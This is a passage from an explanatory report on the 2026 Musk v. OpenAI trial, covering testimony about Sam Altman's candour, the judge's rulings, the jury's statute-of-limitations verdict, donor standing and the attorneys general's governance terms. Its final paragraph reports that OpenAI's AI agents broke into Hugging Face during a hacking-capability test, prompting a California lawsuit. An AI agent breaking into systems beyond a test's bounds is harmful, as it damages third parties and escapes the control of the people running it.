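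Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told people it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Schizer's opinion that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman made the false statement, but it does not establish that OpenAI skipped the review.

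### False statements, withheld information and mixed messages

Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all questioned Altman's candour in their testimony, Sutskever in person and the others by video. They did not all describe the same behaviour, and the differences matter because a manager can be evasive or inconsistent without lying.

Sutskever made the broadest accusation, a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley also accused Altman of lying, but as one of several "buckets of concerns", along with resistance to oversight and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice's report doesn't identify a specific lie, and the board had heard part of what she described from other people.

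Toner put more weight on what the board could not find out. She said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Her best-known examples come from a podcast interview in May 2024, when she was not under oath. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The ChatGPT launch is an omission, but the fund comes nearer to a false statement because, by her account, Altman kept giving that assurance without mentioning the fund.

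Molo also pressed Altman about what he told a Senate committee in 2023. Altman had said he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest he held through another company. Altman told the jury that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

The charge with the most first-hand support is that Altman told different people different things. Murati described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News Musk v Altman Trial Day 6 2026* (2026). When asked whether he had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she replied, "Not always." She said yes when lawyers asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had set executives against one another. Sutskever's story about Pachocki describes similar conduct.

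This charge is also the easiest to explain innocently. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* said the complaints by Sutskever and Murati were about a "conflict-averse management style". Someone who hates conflict may tell each colleague what they hope to hear without planning to deceive anyone. Peters reported that Murati called her criticism "completely management related". But the motive made little practical difference to the directors, who were part-time and had few other ways of knowing what the company was doing. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure only worked if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

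The four accounts are also less independent than they appear, because Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence and he passed it on to Toner and McCauley. Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. But both directors had their own dealings with Altman, and McCauley had served since 2018, so the case against him does not rest on Murati's evidence alone.

Murati's own conduct is hard to interpret. She gave Sutskever much of the material for his memo, and he testified that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she then supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. During the crisis, Altman texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."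 Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that the documents she produced mostly make her own story more confusing.

### Altman's answer

Altman took the stand on 12 May, the day after Sutskever. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. "I think so," Altman said. Molo then listed the four witnesses and asked Altman whether he agreed with them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

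Altman did not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Ringer (2026) quoted him as saying that he was in a "fog of war" that weekend and had to "clean up a mess I didn't make". He said he had been angry and hurt and at first did not want to return. When he agreed to, he wanted a new board that was stable and "would work with me". Molo pointed out that Altman ran both the nonprofit and the for-profit it was supposed to oversee, and asked whether he could fire himself. After some resistance, Altman said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

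Witnesses against Altman gave some of the most useful evidence in his favor. Sutskever and Murati knew the accusations better than anyone and still wanted him back. Sutskever also conceded that he had not checked much of the memo. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's side called, agreed under cross-examination that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI took a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI. Her answer helps OpenAI in a comparison with Musk, but it is not evidence about Altman's honesty.

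Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, Bloomberg Law reported. But the jury did not have to decide whether Altman was honest, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

### Evidence from outside the trial

The only formal investigation of the dismissal preceded Musk's suit. After Altman's return, OpenAI's board set up a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, the same explanation Altman gave the jury two years later. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

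Altman's supporters can fairly cite the review's finding that he did not have to be removed, but the review did not find that he told the truth, and its summary does not go through the memo's accusations. The committee's members also got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

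In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Campbell, asked the court to consider a brief in support of Musk's case. They mostly argued that the nonprofit's control over the company was essential to the mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used this control to recruit staff. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, also called Altman "a person of low integrity". He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. Altman had said in May 2024 that he did not know OpenAI's exit documents threatened to take back former employees' vested equity, and that he should have known. Markov's accusation is more specific than much of what the jury heard, but no lawyer cross-examined him on it at trial.

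Three weeks before the trial, the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they had obtained Sutskever's memos and private notes by Dario Amodei, and described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The Reddit user Altruistic-Top9919, in *New Yorker published a major investigation into Sam Altman and OpenAI today*, put Sutskever's memos at about 70 pages, compared with 52 in the deposition. The figures probably differ because Exhibit 19 was the memo about Altman alone, while the magazine's reporters described memos about both Altman and Brockman, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. If so, the Brockman memo accounts for the other 18 pages or so.

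The magazine's quotation from the start of one memo matches the opening that Molo read out in the deposition. The magazine's Sutskever material is therefore largely the same evidence that Eddy had questioned him about, and it relies on Murati in the same way. Amodei's notes, which run to more than 200 pages, are more independent. He worked with Altman himself and left OpenAI almost three years before the dismissal, though he now runs one of its main competitors.

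## What the courts decided and how far a lawsuit can enforce a mission

The jury deliberated for less than two hours before rejecting Musk's case, which had been in federal court for 21 months. By then Gonzalez Rogers had issued three long rulings, none of which settled whether OpenAI had broken a duty to Musk.

### The rulings before trial

Musk first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win, that waiting for a trial would cause harm no court could later repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured the order. She refused on 4 March 2025 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), because she thought the question of whether a charitable trust existed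 could be decided either way.

But she wrote that if a trust existed, the other tests would favour Musk, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would do "significant and irreparable harm". Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). She offered Musk an early trial on this claim because the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

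His other requests failed more plainly. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors, but it could not produce an investor's statement confirming this and had itself raised over $11 billion. Musk also objected to two people with ties to both Microsoft and OpenAI's board, but both had left the board before he raised the claim. His self-dealing claim failed because in California only the attorney general, a charity's current insiders, and people authorised by the attorney general can bring one. Musk had asked for that authorisation but received no reply.

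On 1 May 2025 the judge found that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to an express contract, but she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported. His fraud and unjust enrichment claims also survived. OpenAI was already arguing that he had sued too late, but the judge said she could not yet decide the point because the email it relied on did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, according to Courthouse News. That October, after she ordered Musk to narrow his claims further, he kept the unjust enrichment claim and dropped the implied contract claim.

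The order of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published, sent the case to trial. At that stage the judge had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who was resisting dismissal, so the order was not a prediction that he would win. She found genuine disputes about whether he had attached conditions to his gifts and when he should have realised that OpenAI was breaking them. She also let the jury consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. The evidence included notes from October 2020 in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of needing to think through Musk's view of "closed openai".

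### What the jury answered

The verdict form had eight questions and the jurors answered two, MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported. They ticked "yes" when asked whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim, and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. The form then told them to skip everything else. According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they left these matters undecided:

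- whether Altman, Brockman or the nonprofit had breached a charitable trust
- whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves
- whether Microsoft had aided a breach
- whether Musk had delayed unreasonably, to the defendants' cost (a defence called laches)
- whether Musk's own conduct made it unfair for him to win (a defence called unclean hands)

OpenAI based the unclean hands defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The jury therefore cleared neither side. Some reports got this wrong, including MLex's summary, which described the verdict as a finding that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" the trust.

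The nine jurors were unanimous. Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on possible remedies when a courtroom deputy handed her the note, Ruwitch reported. She dismissed the claims aloud, including the one against Microsoft, and said a short written ruling would follow. She said she was ready to dismiss "on the spot" because there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026)).

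### When the clock started

For the trust claim, the jurors had to consider whether Musk should have known of the alleged wrong more than three years before he sued. For the unjust enrichment claim, the limit was two years. The table compares what he knew, and when, with the two cut-off dates.

| Date | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Began to suspect he was "being swindled", by his own testimony, and stopped his quarterly gifts |
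| 31 August 2018 | Received draft terms for OpenAI LP from Altman and did not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Received a draft announcement of the capped-profit company and did not reply |
| 11 March 2019 | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm" |
| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Made his last payment, and wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
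| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| October 2022 | Complained to Altman by text about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, calling it a "bait and switch" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Sued in federal court |

Musk relied on the discovery rule, under which the limitations period does not start until a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. In describing the capped-profit company to Musk in 2019, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap was above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how the cap worked or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk said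 he understood what had happened only with the $10 billion Microsoft deal. He was not consistent about the date. In the January order his lawyers put it in 2023, but according to FindLaw's report on the verdict, he discovered the broken promise in 2022.

This was a reasonable argument. A charity may lawfully own a business, so learning in 2019 that OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary did not necessarily mean learning of a breach. Transferring most of the charity's assets to the subsidiary is much closer to a breach, and Musk says he didn't know this had happened.

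The jurors have not explained why they rejected Musk's argument that he had no reason to investigate until 2022, but his own statements had made it harder to defend. By his own reading of events, both of the conditions he claimed, nonprofit status and open source, were visibly in trouble by September 2020, when he complained in public that OpenAI's exclusive licence of its GPT-3 model to Microsoft seemed "the opposite of open". He further weakened the argument by insisting in his testimony that he had suspected a trick in 2017.

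If Musk had sued over a narrower promise, that the nonprofit would control the business, the threatened breach would have been OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to end that control, and his suit would clearly not have been late. But OpenAI dropped that proposal, so he would have had much less to sue over.

### The "calendar technicality"

Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He also wrote that the decision gave people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they could hide it for a few years, according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long to sue*.

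The second complaint is mistaken, because the discovery rule exists for wrongs that someone conceals. The jury found that Musk knew enough, or should have. The deadline also has a practical purpose. As *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) explains, people spend money and make decisions believing that what they are doing is allowed, and after long enough, undoing it all can do more harm than the original wrong. After September 2020, Microsoft committed another $12.75 billion to OpenAI, and thousands of people took jobs there. Memories also fade, and much of this trial was about what four men had understood one another to mean in 2015 and 2017.

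Still, it is odd that a claim over a charitable trust, which exists to protect the public, expired because of what one donor knew. California law partly addresses this by giving the state's attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, under section 12596 of the Government Code. If the ten years began when OpenAI LP was created, the state would have until 2029.

### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be hard to win, since when he should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

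Musk also faced the rule that a losing party can normally appeal only once the judge has dealt with every claim. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still waiting for a second phase, and his lawyer Steven Molo expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal before those were resolved, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. By early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit had issued no reported decision on the verdict. The notice of appeal that xAI filed in July was in a separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

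### What a private lawsuit has to supply

Missing the deadline was an avoidable mistake. A donor who sued within three years of March 2019 would have met it, but how far would that lawsuit have got?

Musk would first need standing, the legal right to sue, and his case made some progress on that point. Lawyers used to regard a gift to charity as finished once the donor had made it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and legal scholars, publishes "Restatements" that summarise US law. Its second Restatement of trusts, from 1959, ruled out suits by the "settlor", the person who creates a trust. The third, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who may sue, partly because of society's interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations.

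California courts had been moving the same way. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court allowed a charity's trustees to sue, partly because leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. In 2005 a state appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that UCLA had not properly filled. Gonzalez Rogers followed these cases. She also held that Musk still had standing even though he gave through donor-advised funds, because otherwise donors could not enforce "a large swath of charitable trusts". Her ruling is useful to future donors, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and no higher court has reviewed it. It would not help an employee who joined OpenAI because of its mission, or a member of the public.

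An enforceable promise is harder to establish. Musk needed a trial because he had only emails and testimony, though the judge was willing to let a jury find a promise in them. A donor who wants to bind an AI company could ask for a signed gift agreement, which Musk had the money and lawyers to get in 2015. The agreement would state the gift's purpose, what would count as a breach and who may enforce it.

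The lawsuit was most effective at forcing disclosure. It made the private notes and the sworn testimony about Altman public, even though Musk lost. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that a ruling on timing "does not unburn what was burned during three weeks of testimony". But a court compels disclosure only of what is relevant to the claims, so the trial was a poor way to examine whether OpenAI builds AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She also barred Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom Musk had called, from using the word "extinction".

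The remedy would have been the hardest part. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit, but the nonprofit was also a defendant and owned about a quarter of the company, so it would have borne about a quarter of whatever the company paid. Undoing the restructuring would have meant taking shares from employees and investors who had made no promise to Musk. A judge could more easily have removed the nonprofit's officers, but would then have had to let OpenAI's existing board, which included Altman, choose their successors.

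### A rival as plaintiff

Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, in March 2023, about a year before he first sued. On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on his request for an injunction, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer for all its assets from a group of for-profit investors. Musk was still asking the judge to keep those assets in a charity. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction, but the judge wrote that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

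OpenAI countersued in April 2025 for unfair competition and interference with its business relationships, alleging that Musk was using bad-faith tactics to slow it down. Those counterclaims have not yet gone to trial. xAI separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets and lost in June 2026, when a San Francisco judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal them (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). These disputes make it hard to believe that Musk sued only to protect a charity. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a giant irony", noting that Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field.

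A self-interested plaintiff can still be right. Musk's motives in 2024 do not change what Brockman wrote in 2017, and Murati's testimony is no less credible because a competitor's lawyers asked for it. Few disinterested people could have paid for this case. If courts accepted only disinterested plaintiffs, a charity's leaders would rarely have to answer to anyone except the state.

Musk's motives matter more for how he ran the case. He decided which claims to drop, including fraud, which he dropped just before the trial. He could have settled on terms that suited xAI. He also asked for remedies that would have badly damaged his main competitor even if every dollar had gone to the nonprofit. A judge can correct for some of this, for instance by refusing a remedy that helps the plaintiff more than the charity, but she cannot make him sue earlier or bring a claim against his will.

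### What the attorneys general could do

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, did not face Musk's difficulties with standing. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the suit as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when he did not respond. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join. Reuters reported at the time that the office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest.

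Both offices negotiated with OpenAI instead. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published her terms in a statement of no objection in October 2025, and Bonta put his in a memorandum of understanding with the company. The terms preserve the nonprofit's power over appointments and require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify both offices before making major changes to its governance.

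These terms are more specific than anything Musk could point to in his emails, and the two attorneys general who agreed to them can certainly sue. But the terms depend on the nonprofit's directors being willing to overrule the company's, and at the time of the trial the two boards were identical except for one person. Local News Matters called the chance of one overruling the other "only a theoretical possibility". The attorneys general also negotiated in private, so the public learned far less from them than from Musk's trial.

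It is uncertain whether Musk's suit helped produce this outcome, but the timing suggests it may have. Gonzalez Rogers warned in March 2025 that the conversion might do irreparable harm, and on 1 May she let most of the suit go forward. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Musk's lawyers called the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, and continued the suit.

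OpenAI said instead that it had changed course after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. That is probably most of the reason. Delaware had told the court in December 2024 that it was already reviewing the conversion, and a company is unlikely to redesign itself in the four days after a ruling. The attorneys general could also have sued to block the plan without any dispute over their right to do so. But because Musk sued, a federal judge had said in writing that the conversion might be unlawful, which must have somewhat weakened OpenAI's position in those talks. OpenAI still completed the restructuring six months before the trial began.

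California has since brought its own lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The state sued four months later, on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). As reported, the state's case does not depend on what anyone promised Musk in 2015.
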